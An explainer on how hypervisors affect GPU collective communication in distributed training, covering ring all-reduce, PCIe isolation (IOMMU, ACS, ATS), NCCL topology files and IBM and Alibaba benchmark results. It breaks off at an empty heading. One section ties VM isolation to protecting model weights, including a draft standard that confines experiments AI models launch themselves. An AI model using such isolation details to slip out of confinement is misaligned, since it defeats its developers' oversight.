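# What cloud GPU virtual machines show about the cost of isolating distributed training

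## Why might a virtual machine slow down a large training job?

Developers train large AI models on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. A server in such a cluster typically holds eight GPUs, and one training job may occupy hundreds of servers for weeks. On a bare-metal server, the operating system runs directly on the hardware. Most of the largest cloud providers also offer GPU servers with a hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines (VMs) and isolates them from each other and from the host. Each VM has its own guest operating system, which can access only the memory and devices that the hypervisor assigns to it.

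Engineers have long assumed that this extra layer slows training down. Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024), in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, call bare metal the generally accepted route to the best AI performance. They say IBM still chose VMs for Vela, the training cluster in its public cloud, because staff can switch a server from training to running finished models within minutes and change its software stack in the process. Whether VMs still slow training down depends mostly on how GPUs exchange data, because every GPU in the job takes part in that exchange at every training step.

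### What the GPUs exchange

A single GPU would take far too long to train a large model, and often lacks the memory to hold one. The simplest way to divide the work is data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model's parameters (its weights) and processes its own share of the training examples. From those examples it computes a gradient, an array that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. The GPUs then have to combine their gradients so that every copy of the model receives the same update. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums the gradients and gives every GPU the result. An all-reduce is a type of collective communication, an exchange in which a whole group of GPUs takes part.

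The gradient arrays are large even for small models. *Vela* (Mohan, Walkup and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BERT-Large, a language model with about 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its gradients take up about 57 MB for each of its 24 layers, or about 1.4 GB per exchange. PyTorch, the software framework the IBM team used, collects gradients into "buckets", 25 MB each by default, and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, while the GPU is still computing the remaining gradients. On 128 GPUs joined by an ordinary network, the team got better performance than with the default by using buckets of about 200 MB.

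Many models are too large for every GPU to keep a full copy. In fully sharded training, each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters, and two other collectives replace the all-reduce. Before the GPUs compute a layer, an all-gather collects its slices and gives every GPU the whole layer. Afterwards, a reduce-scatter sums the gradients, as an all-reduce would, but leaves each GPU with only its own slice of the sum. Sharding saves memory but increases traffic, since the GPUs now exchange parameters as well as gradients. On 1,280 GPUs, Mohan and colleagues measured no significant difference in throughput between the three operations. This is less surprising given that an all-reduce can be a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather.

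### A ring of four GPUs

Most of these jobs use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective communication, for the exchange. One of its standard methods arranges the GPUs in a ring, where each GPU sends only to the next. Suppose that GPUs A, B, C and D each hold an array cut into four pieces of one number each. In the first step, A sends its piece 1 to B, B sends its piece 2 to C, C sends its piece 3 to D, and D sends its piece 4 to A, all at the same time. Each GPU adds the piece it receives to its own copy of that piece and sends the sum on in the next step.

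| | GPU A | GPU B | GPU C | GPU D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| Sum after exchange 1 | piece 4: 4004 | piece 1: 11 | piece 2: 220 | piece 3: 3300 |
| Sum after exchange 2 | piece 3: 3303 | piece 4: 4044 | piece 1: 111 | piece 2: 2220 |
| Sum after exchange 3 | piece 2: 2222 | piece 3: 3333 | piece 4: 4444 | piece 1: 1111 |

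The first three exchanges, called the reduce-scatter, leave each GPU with a different completed piece. The next three, called the all-gather, pass the completed pieces round the ring without any more adding, until all four GPUs hold 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444. The whole all-reduce takes six exchanges for four GPUs, and 2(*n* − 1) for *n* GPUs.

The time follows directly. Let *S* be the size of the array, *B* the bandwidth of each link, and *a* the fixed delay before data starts to arrive at the next GPU. Each exchange moves one piece of size *S*/*n*, so the total time is

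*t* = 2(*n* − 1)(*a* + *S*/(*nB*))

*Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a delay of about 6 microseconds per hop for the protocol that NCCL uses for large transfers. The paper's tests ran on a machine whose network links carry 25 GB/s in each direction. With those values, four GPUs need 60 milliseconds to all-reduce 1 GB, and the six delays add less than 0.1 milliseconds. For a 64 KB array, however, each piece crosses the link in 0.64 microseconds after a 6-microsecond delay, so the delay takes up more than 90% of the time.

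Engineers usually report the result as a bandwidth. Dividing *S* by *t* gives what NCCL's test programs call algorithm bandwidth, but this number is awkward to compare with the speed of a link, because in a ring every GPU has to send almost twice the size of the array. The tests therefore also print a bus bandwidth:

bus bandwidth = (*S*/*t*) × 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

For all-gather and reduce-scatter, which each do half the work of an all-reduce, the factor is (*n* − 1)/*n*, according to code quoted in the NVIDIA forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* In the four-GPU all-reduce example, moving 1 GB in 60 milliseconds gives an algorithm bandwidth of 16.7 GB/s and a bus bandwidth of 25 GB/s, which equals the speed of the link. AMD's *RCCL Benchmarking*, documentation for a rival library, recommends bus bandwidth as the better measure of how fully the hardware is used in large collectives.

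Substituting the formula for *t* into the definition gives bus bandwidth = *B*/(1 + *naB*/*S*). A ring reaches half the speed of its links when *S* equals *naB*. With the values above, that is 0.6 MB on four GPUs and about 154 MB on 1,024. Whether an array is "small" therefore depends on the size of the job. If an array keeps the links busy on a few servers, delays may still take up most of its transfer time on a hundred servers.

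Measurements on Vela follow this pattern. On 1,024 GPUs, Gershon and colleagues recorded an all-reduce throughput of 2 GB/s for 8 MB and more than 20 GB/s for 500 MB and above. Mohan and colleagues found that a 64 MB all-reduce lost about 78 per cent of its performance between 16 GPUs and 1,752. The formula, using the delay and link speed of another machine, gives a loss of about 80 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because the formula assumes a single kind of link, while Vela's GPUs have very fast links inside each server and much slower ones between servers. Hu and colleagues considered a similar quantitative model but dropped it because four GPUs in one server behave so differently from four GPUs in four servers. NCCL also tends to switch methods for small arrays, using a tree instead of a ring and protocols with a delay of 1 or 2 microseconds per hop. The formula is most useful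 for seeing which of its two terms a given change would worsen.

### Where a hypervisor can cost time

A hypervisor can slow an all-reduce by raising *a*, which mainly affects small arrays, or by lowering *B*, which mainly affects large ones. On a ring of 1,024 GPUs, one extra microsecond per hop lengthens a 64 MB all-reduce by about 12 per cent and a 2 GB all-reduce by about 1 per cent. There are three places where a hypervisor might raise *a* or lower *B*.

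The first possible source of delay is the processor and its memory. GPUs do the arithmetic, but the processor starts their work, feeds them data and, as Hu and colleagues describe, runs a helper thread that starts each network transfer. In a VM, every memory address must be translated twice, from the program's address to the guest's and then from the guest's to the real one. The processor has to look up translations often with the usual small memory pages, and less often with large ones. Servers with two processors can have another problem. Each processor has its own memory and its own nearby GPUs, and if the hypervisor hides that layout from the guest, data may take a longer route through the other processor. Mohan and colleagues list large pages and a correct map of which GPU is near which processor among the changes that brought their VMs close to bare-metal performance.

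Interrupts may also slow the job down. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor switch to handling it, for instance when data has arrived. On bare metal it reaches the operating system directly. Under a hypervisor the processor may have to leave the guest, run hypervisor code and then return to the guest. This adds only a short delay, but a ring can incur it 2(*n* − 1) times. Software can avoid the delay by polling, which means checking a memory location repeatedly until it changes, as NCCL's fastest protocol for small messages does.

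A virtual machine can slow training most on the path between GPU and network. Over an ordinary TCP connection, the server copies data from the GPU into main memory and then from main memory to the network adapter, so the data crosses the link to the processor twice. Large clusters avoid most of this with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which an adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. RDMA commonly runs over InfiniBand, a dedicated network fabric, or over Ethernet, where it is called RoCE. GPUDirect RDMA also lets the adapter read and write GPU memory directly, with no copy in main memory. On 1,024 of Vela's GPUs, Mohan and colleagues measured a peak all-reduce throughput with GPUDirect RDMA about twice that of plain RoCE and five times that of TCP.

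A hypervisor can block this short path. If it gives the guest an emulated network adapter, every packet passes through the hypervisor's software. Passthrough avoids this by giving the VM direct control of a physical device or a share of one. Even with passthrough, the checks that stop a guest's devices from reaching memory outside the VM can force traffic between the GPU and the adapter to go up through the processor and back, which lowers *B*.

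### Why it matters for protecting model weights

For most purposes, the parameters that training produces are the model, so anyone who copies them can run it without paying for the training. Every GPU server in a training job holds some or all of these parameters in memory, alongside a lot of software that the developer did not write.

RAND, an American research organisation, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that third-party code makes up a large part, and often the majority, of most organisations' code, and that attackers target it deliberately. The report, which introduced five security levels for AI developers, gives the example of a backdoor found in 2024 in a common Linux utility, which a maintainer of an open-source project had unknowingly included. The codebases of leading AI companies can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*,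 so nobody reads all of the code.

Malicious code that gains administrator rights in the operating system of a bare-metal server controls the server, including its network settings. If the training job runs in a VM, the code controls the guest, but the hypervisor and any filters outside the guest can still limit where data goes, as long as the VM's isolation holds. Developers might therefore use a VM so that they don't have to trust every library in the training job.

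The nearest thing to a published requirement is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of controls for RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The draft places training, and all other work that touches the protected weights, in "Weight Enclaves" where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Code that has not passed full human review, such as experiments that AI models write and launch themselves, must stay outside the enclaves in "confined physical or virtual machine environments" with limited privileges. The VM option is for confining these experiments, and the draft does not require a VM around the main training job.

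The speed of a VM matters both for unreviewed code and for reviewed code inside the enclave. An experiment on unreviewed code may itself be a training run over many GPUs, so any slowdown from the VM would affect it. Inside the enclave, the reason to use a VM is that review might miss something, which is hard to dismiss with so much code to review. A VM would not protect against a compromised host, though, because the hypervisor is part of the host. Thiergart and colleagues treat host compromise as a separate danger and want accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that can deny the host access to their memory, whatever privileges the host has.

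A slowdown matters because developers choose their own security, at least for now. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security is at a disadvantage if its main competitors do not do the same. The task force behind the draft standard likewise describes its work as sensitive to competitive pressure and the speed of innovation. If a VM made a 100-day run on 10,000 GPUs 5 per cent longer, the developer would lose five days and 1.2 million GPU-hours. At 30 per cent it would lose a month, and a company seems unlikely to accept that by choice while its rivals train on bare metal.

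## How does data get from a GPU in one virtual machine to a GPU in another?

In a well-configured VM, the hypervisor does most of its work before training starts, when it assigns devices and memory to the guest and records the assignment in hardware tables. The devices then move data according to those tables, without running hypervisor code.

### The layout of a GPU server

Inside a server, GPUs, network adapters and fast disks connect to the processor through PCIe, the standard link for such devices. The links form a tree. The root complex, the part of the processor that joins PCIe to main memory, is at the top, and PCIe switches are below it. GPUs and adapters usually sit under the same switch. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on VM settings shows the layout of a server with eight H200 GPUs, in which each GPU shares a switch with one InfiniBand adapter.

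GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between GPUs, which bypasses PCIe. A training VM usually gets all the GPUs of its server, and NVIDIA's *Configuring Virtual Machines* recommends giving such a VM the NVLink switches as well. PCIe therefore matters mainly for data that leaves the server.

Each device on the tree occupies a range of addresses. *Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the network of Alibaba's AI cloud, gives the example of a toy server whose GPU memory has the addresses 0x00 to 0x0F, the adapter's registers 0x10 to 0x1F, and main memory 0x20 to 0xFF (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number). To read or write, the adapter puts the target address on the link, and the switch compares it with the ranges. A request for 0x00 can go straight across the switch to the GPU. A request for 0x20 has to go up to the root complex, because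 main memory is on the other side of it. Engineers call direct exchange between two devices peer-to-peer traffic, and it is what makes GPUDirect RDMA fast.

### What the hypervisor sets up

On Linux hosts, passthrough usually relies on the VFIO (Virtual Function I/O) driver. VFIO replaces the host's ordinary GPU driver, and a normal GPU driver inside the guest then controls the hardware. VFIO maps the device's registers into the guest's address space, so the guest's driver can write to them as it would on bare metal.

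A VM normally gets whole GPUs, but only a share of each network adapter. Adapters are shared through SR-IOV (Single Root I/O Virtualization), a standard that lets one adapter appear on the PCIe tree as several. One of these, the physical function, is the full adapter with all its management controls. The others are virtual functions, reduced versions that each have their own registers, queues and PCIe identity. *Virtualizing AMD Instinct™ MI355X GPUs with AMD Pensando™ Pollara 400 AI NIC* (Chakrawar and Carp, 2026) explains that the cloud provider Crusoe keeps the physical function on the host for management and gives the guest virtual functions for its RDMA traffic. SR-IOV was meant for sharing an adapter between guests. In a training cluster one VM often has the adapter to itself, but using a virtual function still lets the host keep control of the adapter's configuration.

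A guest that controls a real device could misuse it, because an adapter will write to whatever address its driver supplies. The IOMMU, a unit in the root complex, protects against this by translating and checking the addresses devices use. The hypervisor loads it with a table of the guest's memory, and the IOMMU blocks any request from the guest's devices for an address that is not in the table.

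This table is correct only while the guest's memory stays in place. A host normally moves idle memory pages to disk and reuses the space, and an adapter that still had the old address would then write into somebody else's data. The hypervisor prevents this by pinning the guest's memory, which forbids the host to move it. Since a program in the guest may use any page for RDMA, the hypervisor has to pin all of them. Lu and colleagues found that this typically takes 390 seconds for a VM with 1.6 TB of memory. This delay occurs only when the VM starts and adds no time to a training step.

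Passthrough also makes live migration, which moves a VM to another host while it runs, much harder. Hypervisors can often migrate an ordinary VM this way, but they cannot easily copy the internal state of physical devices that the guest controls. Microsoft lists live migration as unsupported for its H100 training VMs.

### One message, step by step

Because a VM translates addresses twice, each buffer has three of them: the guest virtual address that the program uses, the guest physical address, which only looks like a location in real memory, and the host physical address, which is the actual location. The toy server has one buffer in main memory and one in GPU memory:

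| Buffer | Guest virtual address | Guest physical address | Host physical address |
|---|---|---|---|
| In main memory | 0xD4 | 0xA8 | 0x20 |
| In GPU memory | 0xFB | 0xE0 | 0x00 |

The guest's tables map the addresses in the second column to those in the third. The hypervisor's tables, including the one in the IOMMU, map the addresses in the third column to those in the fourth. Suppose NCCL, running in this VM, has to send the GPU buffer's contents to a GPU in another VM.

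1. NCCL registers the buffer at 0xFB with the network adapter. The guest's GPU driver supplies the guest physical address, 0xE0. It does so through an NVIDIA kernel module called nvidia-peermem or through DMA-BUF, a newer Linux interface for sharing buffers between devices.
2. The adapter's driver stores the pair 0xFB and 0xE0 in the adapter's memory translation table. The other VM registers its own buffer in the same way, and the two programs exchange what the sender needs: the address of the receiving buffer and a key that permits access to it.
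3. When the data is ready, NCCL's helper thread writes a short work request into a queue. It then writes to the adapter's doorbell, a register that makes the adapter check the queue.
4. The adapter looks up 0xFB in its table and finds 0xE0. It obtains the host physical address, 0x00, and reads the data from GPU memory across the PCIe switch.
5. The adapter sends the data over the network in packets that carry the receiving buffer's address and key. The remote adapter looks these up in its own table, obtains a host physical address in the same way, and writes the data into the other GPU's memory.
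6. The adapters record that the transfer is complete, and NCCL finds the record by polling.

The hypervisor has no part in any of these steps. It created the virtual function, mapped the doorbell into the guest, pinned the memory and loaded the IOMMU before NCCL started. A program registers its main communication buffers once and reuses them, so only the steps from step 3 onward recur. In those steps, the guest's write to the doorbell reaches the adapter directly, and the two adapters carry out the rest of the transfer.

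On bare metal, the steps are the same except for the addresses. The driver can look up host physical addresses, so it stores the pair 0xFB and 0x00 in the adapter's table, and the adapter needs one lookup instead of two. A driver in a guest cannot do this because the guest has no access to the host's memory map. The additional lookup is the only work a VM necessarily adds to each transfer. It takes very little time if the adapter already has the result, but it has a much larger effect on the route the data takes.

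### Why the direct path closes

The additional lookup takes place in the IOMMU, at the top of the PCIe tree, while the GPU and the adapter are together at the bottom. If a request goes directly from one to the other, it never reaches the IOMMU, which is supposed to translate and check it.

Suppose the guest in the toy server has another buffer, this one in main memory, at guest physical address 0x05. The adapter puts 0x05 on the link. Because that address falls between 0x00 and 0x0F, the switch delivers the data to the GPU, where it overwrites something, instead of to main memory. A malicious guest could do this deliberately to target a device that belongs to the host or another VM.

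Access Control Services (ACS) are PCIe settings that prevent this. With ACS redirection on, a switch sends every request from one device to another up to the root complex, where the IOMMU translates the address and sends the request back down only if the guest is allowed to access that address. ACS also determines how Linux divides devices into IOMMU groups. A group is the smallest set of devices that the host can isolate, so the host must assign all the devices in a group to the same VM or to none. Without ACS, all the devices behind a switch may form a single group.

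The detour slows collective communication. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends and receives at the same time, which with a 400 Gb/s adapter means 50 GB/s out and 50 GB/s in. If both streams go up to the root complex and back, the link above the switch has to carry 100 GB/s in each direction. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link, as in current H100 servers, carries about 63 GB/s. Even with an ideal root complex, the GPU and its adapter would therefore exchange data at less than two thirds of full speed, and real root complexes can be far slower. In *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, a talk for Linux kernel developers, Yan reported that GPUDirect RDMA on one H100 server ran at about 85 Gb/s with the detour and about 390 Gb/s without it.

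NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* tells bare-metal operators to turn ACS off, because redirection causes a large loss of performance or even a hang. According to the same page, ACS has to stay on in VMs because they need it to function.

Because the GPU and the adapter belong to the same VM, traffic between them may not need to be isolated. Linux lets an administrator switch off redirection for selected devices and put them in one group, an option Yan considered. In Yan's tests, though, turning ACS off made no difference inside the VM, where throughput stayed at about 85 Gb/s. The likely reason, based on the address table, is that the adapter in the VM only has the guest physical address of the GPU buffer, 0xE0. On the toy server, that address lies in the range of main memory, so the switch sends the request upwards whether ACS is on or not. The direct path needs the real address, 0x00, which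 only the IOMMU can supply.

### How cached translations open it again

Address Translation Services (ATS) let the adapter fetch the real address in advance. The adapter sends 0xE0 to the IOMMU as a translation request, with no data attached. The IOMMU checks that the guest may use this address and returns 0x00. The adapter stores the translation in a small address translation cache. From then on, it uses 0x00 in its requests and marks them as already translated in the PCIe packet header. The switch sends marked requests directly to the GPU.

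ACS stays on throughout and still redirects everything without the mark. The combination depends on a few settings in the switches and root ports, for which NVIDIA gives exact values:

| ACS setting | Value for VMs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request and completion redirection | On | Untranslated traffic between devices goes up to the root complex |
| Direct translated peer-to-peer | On | Translated requests may cross the switch directly |
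| Translation blocking | Off | If on, the port would reject translated requests |
| Source validation | On | The port rejects requests that carry a false sender number |

The administrator sets these values on the host and must set them again after every restart, because the switches do not retain them. ATS is off by default on NVIDIA's adapters. Turning it on requires restarting the whole host, because restarting the VM does not fully reinitialise the card. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* gives the same basic advice for AMD GPUs, that ACS may stay on in virtualised systems as long as ATS is also on.

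To use this method on Vela, Mohan and colleagues at IBM changed settings in five layers: the server's firmware, the network adapter, the hypervisor, the definition of the VM and the guest's operating system. They changed ATS settings in three of these layers. They also enabled relaxed ordering, which allows some PCIe transfers to overtake others. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, a reference for NCCL's settings, this can greatly help InfiniBand performance in virtualised environments.

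ATS has two weaknesses. First, the switch forwards any request that carries the mark, so isolation now depends partly on the adapter marking only addresses that the IOMMU has approved. Second, in Alibaba's experience, the cache holds translations for only tens of thousands of memory pages. When a translation is missing, the adapter has to get it from the IOMMU before it can continue, so frequent misses lower throughput. With the usual 4 KB pages, 50,000 entries cover about 200 MB, which is less than one of the larger all-reduce buffers in Vela's tests. With 2 MB pages, they cover 100 GB, more than the whole memory of an H100.

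Stellar, Alibaba's newer design, avoids the cache for GPU traffic. Software on the host handles set-up commands, including every memory registration, while the doorbell and the data still bypass the host. The adapter's main translation table, which is far larger than the cache, then holds the host physical address directly, as it would on bare metal. The adapter also records whether each buffer is in GPU memory or main memory, and marks only requests to GPU memory as translated. Stellar also does without SR-IOV, because Alibaba wanted to run more than 100 small VMs on some servers, and one of its server models could support GPUDirect RDMA for only 32 virtual functions. That limit hardly matters for a training job in which one VM fills the server.

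### How NCCL finds the nearest adapter

Even with ATS working, the short path exists only between a GPU and an adapter under the same switch. The eight GPUs and eight adapters on the H200 server described above form 64 possible pairs, but only eight of those pairs share a switch, so NCCL has to choose from those eight to use the short path.

NCCL measures the distance between a GPU and a network adapter on the PCIe tree. It distinguishes between pairs on the same switch, pairs joined by several switches, pairs that can communicate only through the processor, and pairs attached to two different processors. It gives priority to closer pairs, and beyond a certain distance it may stop using GPUDirect RDMA and copy data through main memory instead. On bare metal, NCCL reads the tree from /sys, a Linux directory that lists every device and the switch above it.

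In a VM, /sys describes the virtual hardware. Many hypervisors present a flat list of devices without any switches, even though the physical switches still carry the data. NCCL then cannot determine which adapter is close to which GPU. On Vela, Mohan and colleagues noticed that their traffic was crossing the root complex although GPUDirect RDMA was available, and performance was no better than with plain RoCE. They solved the problem by giving NCCL a topology file, a short XML description of the PCIe tree.

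*Decoding Azure's NCCL Topology Files*, a blog post, explains one of these files in detail. The post examines Microsoft's H100 VM, in which the guest has eight GPUs and eight InfiniBand adapters but no switch above any of them. Microsoft's file is about 3 KB long and adds eight invented switches, four for each processor. In outline, the first processor's part looks like this:

```
processor 0
    invented switch 1:  GPU 0001,  adapter 0101
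    invented switch 2:  GPU 0002,  adapter 0102
    invented switch 3:  GPU 0003,  adapter 0103
    invented switch 4:  GPU 0008,  adapter 0104
```

The numbers are the devices' PCIe addresses in the guest. The fourth GPU is 0008 because the NVLink switches occupy the numbers in between. The invented switches have addresses that no real device would use, so they cannot conflict. NCCL reads the file, places each GPU next to its adapter and plans its rings accordingly.

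The post includes a script that rebuilds the file from data in the guest, and the result matches Microsoft's version byte for byte. But the guest's data only shows which processor each device belongs to, so the script pairs GPUs and adapters within each group of four in numerical order. This works because Microsoft's numbering happens to follow the wiring, an assumption that could be wrong on another cloud. Chakrawar and Carp warn that a wrong topology file may slow collectives without causing an error.

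NCCL needs the path to the topology file. Microsoft's images for high-performance computing include a configuration file with this path, but according to the post, a plain Linux image does not, and NCCL then silently falls back on the flat layout. Microsoft's test command specifies a topology file for each type of VM and sets NCCL's distance limit so high that NCCL uses GPUDirect RDMA for any pair. Nebius, a smaller cloud provider, supplies a topology file for its H100 VMs because their layout differs from that of bare metal, and Crusoe does the same for AMD's counterpart to NCCL.

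A second solution is to correct the virtual hardware. NVIDIA describes how an administrator can define virtual PCIe switches in the VM's configuration, attach them to the right virtual processor and place each GPU under the same virtual switch as its adapter. NCCL then finds the correct layout in /sys without a topology file. This takes more work on the host but leaves less for the user to get wrong. Both methods affect only NCCL's choices. They cannot shorten the physical path, so they help little if ATS is off. Turning ATS on also helps little if NCCL picks an adapter on the other processor.

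All of this assumes that the GPU and the adapter share a PCIe switch. Some newer NVIDIA systems instead attach the adapter to the processor, which connects to the GPU over a much faster link called C2C. Data moving between the GPU and the network passes through the processor by design, and NCCL has used GPUDirect RDMA over this route by default since version 2.27. The conflict between ACS and the short path is different on these systems, so measurements from H100 servers may not apply to them.

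### The VMs of the large clouds

Azure's ND series follows the standard design closely. The ND H100 v5 VM has eight H100 GPUs, 96 processor cores and 1,900 GiB of memory. Each GPU has its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand connection, which gives the VM 3.2 Tb/s in total, or 400 GB/s. The later H200 series has the same arrangement. Inside the guest, the InfiniBand adapters appear as SR-IOV virtual functions, one per GPU. One sign of this is that the guest can read the PCIe link speed of the GPUs but not of the adapters. Linux shows an adapter's link speed only for its physical function, which stays on the host. A separate virtual function on an Ethernet adapter carries the VM's ordinary traffic. Azure automatically connects the InfiniBand adapters of VMs that a customer creates in the same group, called a scale set.

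Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud also keep the hypervisor out of the data path, but they use different networks. AWS builds its VMs on Nitro, which moves networking and storage work from the host's processor to dedicated cards. GPU VMs reach the cluster network through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), which lets programs send data without involving the guest's kernel. EFA uses Amazon's own transport protocol instead of InfiniBand or RoCE, so NCCL needs a plugin to work with it. Google's A3 Ultra and A4 VMs use RoCE, and Google also provides an NCCL plugin, called gIB. *GKE and GPUDirect RDMA with DRA*, a guide from the open-source networking project DRANET, shows an A4 VM with eight B200 GPUs, eight RDMA adapters on their own network, and a separate adapter for other traffic. Unlike Azure's H100 VM, the A4 guest in the guide has a usable PCIe layout. Its topology listing shows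 groups of two GPUs and two adapters, with at most one PCIe bridge between any GPU and the adapters in its group.

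## How much all-reduce throughput is lost when the same hardware is tested both ways?

With the hypervisor out of the data path, a well-tuned VM should lose little throughput. Testing this requires running the same benchmark on the same servers with and without a hypervisor. Comparing two separate clusters gives much weaker evidence. In a 2026 account of slow clusters it helped to repair, NVIDIA says that customers' clusters routinely train 8 to 12 per cent slower than its own reference systems with identical GPUs. The usual causes are small differences in firmware, kernel, hypervisor and NCCL settings. Differences of that size would hide a 2 or 3 per cent loss from virtualisation.

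Few organisations can test the same hardware with and without a hypervisor, because cloud customers usually rent servers with one already in place. Most published tests therefore come from companies that own the hardware and also sell VMs or hypervisors. IBM and Alibaba have published the most detailed ones.

### IBM's test on 32 GPUs

Mohan and colleagues used four servers, each with eight A100 GPUs (the generation before the H100) and eight 100 Gb/s network connections. Vela's production servers have four such connections for the same number of GPUs, so the test could load the path between GPU and adapter more heavily than IBM's training jobs do. The VMs ran under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and used passthrough to access whole GPUs and virtual functions of the network adapters.

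The team ran NCCL's all-reduce test on bare metal, in an untuned VM, and in a VM tuned with the changes described above, such as ATS and a topology file. They tested each setup over TCP, plain RoCE and GPUDirect RDMA, with one, two, four and eight adapters and arrays from 8 KB to 8 GB. They published the results as three heat maps, one per protocol, that show throughput by colour. They concluded that a tuned VM can come close to bare metal in collective operations.

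The colour scale for GPUDirect RDMA ends at 97.1 GB/s. Eight 100 Gb/s connections carry 100 GB/s in each direction, so the best run used about 97 per cent of the link speed. The paper labels the scale only "Bandwidth", but it must be bus bandwidth. If it were algorithm bandwidth, a ring of 32 GPUs would need a bus bandwidth of 188 GB/s, almost twice what the adapters can carry.

The untuned VM, whose traffic crossed the root complex, was about as slow as plain RoCE, which topped out at 16.48 GB/s, about a sixth of the best result with GPUDirect RDMA. Tuning helped more when there were more adapters, because each extra adapter adds its full bandwidth if it has a direct path. Otherwise, the adapters have to share the links to the processor, so adding more of them increases throughput little.

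*To virtualize or not to virtualize AI Infrastructure* (Seelam, Mohan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the test on two servers with 16 A100s and 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth each. Tuning raised network throughput in that test by a factor of 2 to 10. IBM's papers contradict each other on one setting of the tuned VM. The 2023 paper lists relaxed PCIe ordering among the features to disable, and the 2025 paper lists it among those to enable. Someone also had to reload NVIDIA's nvidia-peermem module after every restart of the tuned VM.

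### What the heat maps leave open

The heat maps show the range of throughputs and roughly how similar the three set-ups are, but the individual cells have no numbers. Readers therefore can't tell whether bare metal or the tuned VM reached 97.1 GB/s, or how far apart the two were. A reader could easily miss a difference of 3 to 5 per cent between two similar shades, and a loss of about that size would be important to know about.

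Losses on small arrays are even harder to judge. The GPUDirect RDMA colour scale runs from 0.2 to 97.1 GB/s. If the scale is linear, a VM that halved throughput from 0.4 to 0.2 GB/s would shift the colour by only 0.2 per cent of the range. A logarithmic scale would show the halving but would make a 5 per cent loss on large arrays even harder to see.

A ring of 32 GPUs is also too short to expose small delays. An extra microsecond per hop makes a 64 MB all-reduce about 12 per cent slower on 1,024 GPUs, but only about 1 per cent slower on 32. The test is therefore better evidence about bandwidth than about delay. IBM's measurements on more than a thousand GPUs can't isolate the effect of delay either, because they were all made on VMs, with no bare-metal results for comparison.

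The TCP and RoCE maps are less informative about virtualisation than the GPUDirect RDMA map. Both protocols peaked at around 15 GB/s because their data had to cross an older PCIe link between the switches and the processor. Bare metal has the same bottleneck, which could hide a loss elsewhere in the VM.

Mohan and colleagues also measured TCP throughput inside the VM with iperf, a common network testing tool, and came within about 2 per cent of the hardware's theoretical limit. They compared this result with the limit rather than with a bare-metal run, but bare metal cannot exceed the limit either, so virtualisation can have reduced TCP throughput by at most about 2 per cent. This bound is tighter than any the paper gives for all-reduce.

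### Training on the same four servers

IBM's results for whole programs are easier to use because the papers give them as numbers. Mohan and colleagues first tested workloads that run within one server. They copied data between main memory and the GPU, ran matrix multiplication and sorting on the GPU, and trained three language models. The tuned VM performed within about 5 per cent of bare metal in all of these tests.

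For one of these jobs, the translation model NMT-12, Gershon and colleagues report 147,000 words per second on bare metal and 140,000 in the VM, a loss of 4.8 per cent. The job ran on a single server, so the network cannot have caused the loss. Virtualisation evidently added some processor or memory overhead even after tuning.

Other programs ran slightly faster in the VM than on bare metal. Gershon and colleagues attribute this to large memory pages, which IBM's VMs used and its bare-metal servers did not. A bare-metal server with large pages might have been faster, which would make the VM's loss somewhat bigger, but IBM does not seem to have published that comparison.

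Mohan and colleagues then used all 32 GPUs to train NMT-12 and a model built with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large language models. They varied the protocol and the number of adapters, and the VMs again stayed within about 5 per cent of bare metal. Seelam and colleagues report losses generally below 5 per cent on two servers.

The single-server and multi-server results are similar, which suggests that virtualisation did not slow the network noticeably, since the loss should otherwise have grown once the job had to use it. But "about 5 per cent" is an upper bound in both cases, so the multi-server loss could still be two or three points higher. The papers also don't report how much of each training step these jobs spent waiting for communication. A job that rarely waits for the network would run at almost full speed even if its all-reduces were much slower, so training results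 of this kind cannot replace a throughput measurement.

### How Alibaba separates set-up from data

Alibaba's Stellar network also keeps the hypervisor out of data transfers, but it sends set-up commands through the host. Lu and colleagues call these two routes the data path and the control path. A conventional virtual function lets the guest control both.

A connection in Stellar works like this:

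1. A program in the guest asks for a queue pair, which is the send queue and receive queue of one RDMA connection, or registers a buffer.
2. The guest's driver passes the request to the host through virtio, a standard interface between guests and host software.
3. A driver on the host intercepts the request, applies the provider's security rules and configures the adapter.
4. The guest gets direct access to a doorbell register on the adapter and from then on transfers data as it would with a virtual function, without any host software in between.

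Every set-up command takes longer because it has to pass through the host, but a running training job issues few of them.

Because the host sees every registration, it can also pin each 2 MB block of the guest's memory when a device first needs it, instead of pinning all the memory in advance. In a test with 1.6 TB of memory, this cut the time to start a guest from 305 seconds to 20. It also caused a bug during development. A 2 MB block could include the address of a doorbell, and the IOMMU could keep that mapping after the guest had reused the address for something else. A GPU reading its commands from ordinary memory would then access the adapter's doorbell instead, and the system would fail. Alibaba fixed this by moving the doorbells to a separate address range.

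Stellar sends all other traffic, such as TCP, through a second virtual device that is about 5 per cent slower than the virtual function it replaced. Lu and colleagues accept the slowdown because TCP mostly carries control messages in their training jobs.

The design also moves some of the work of isolation to the adapter, because Stellar's virtual devices all share one PCIe identity. The adapter gives each guest its own registers and its own protection domain, a label that prevents a queue pair from accessing memory in another domain.

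### Alibaba's overhead tests

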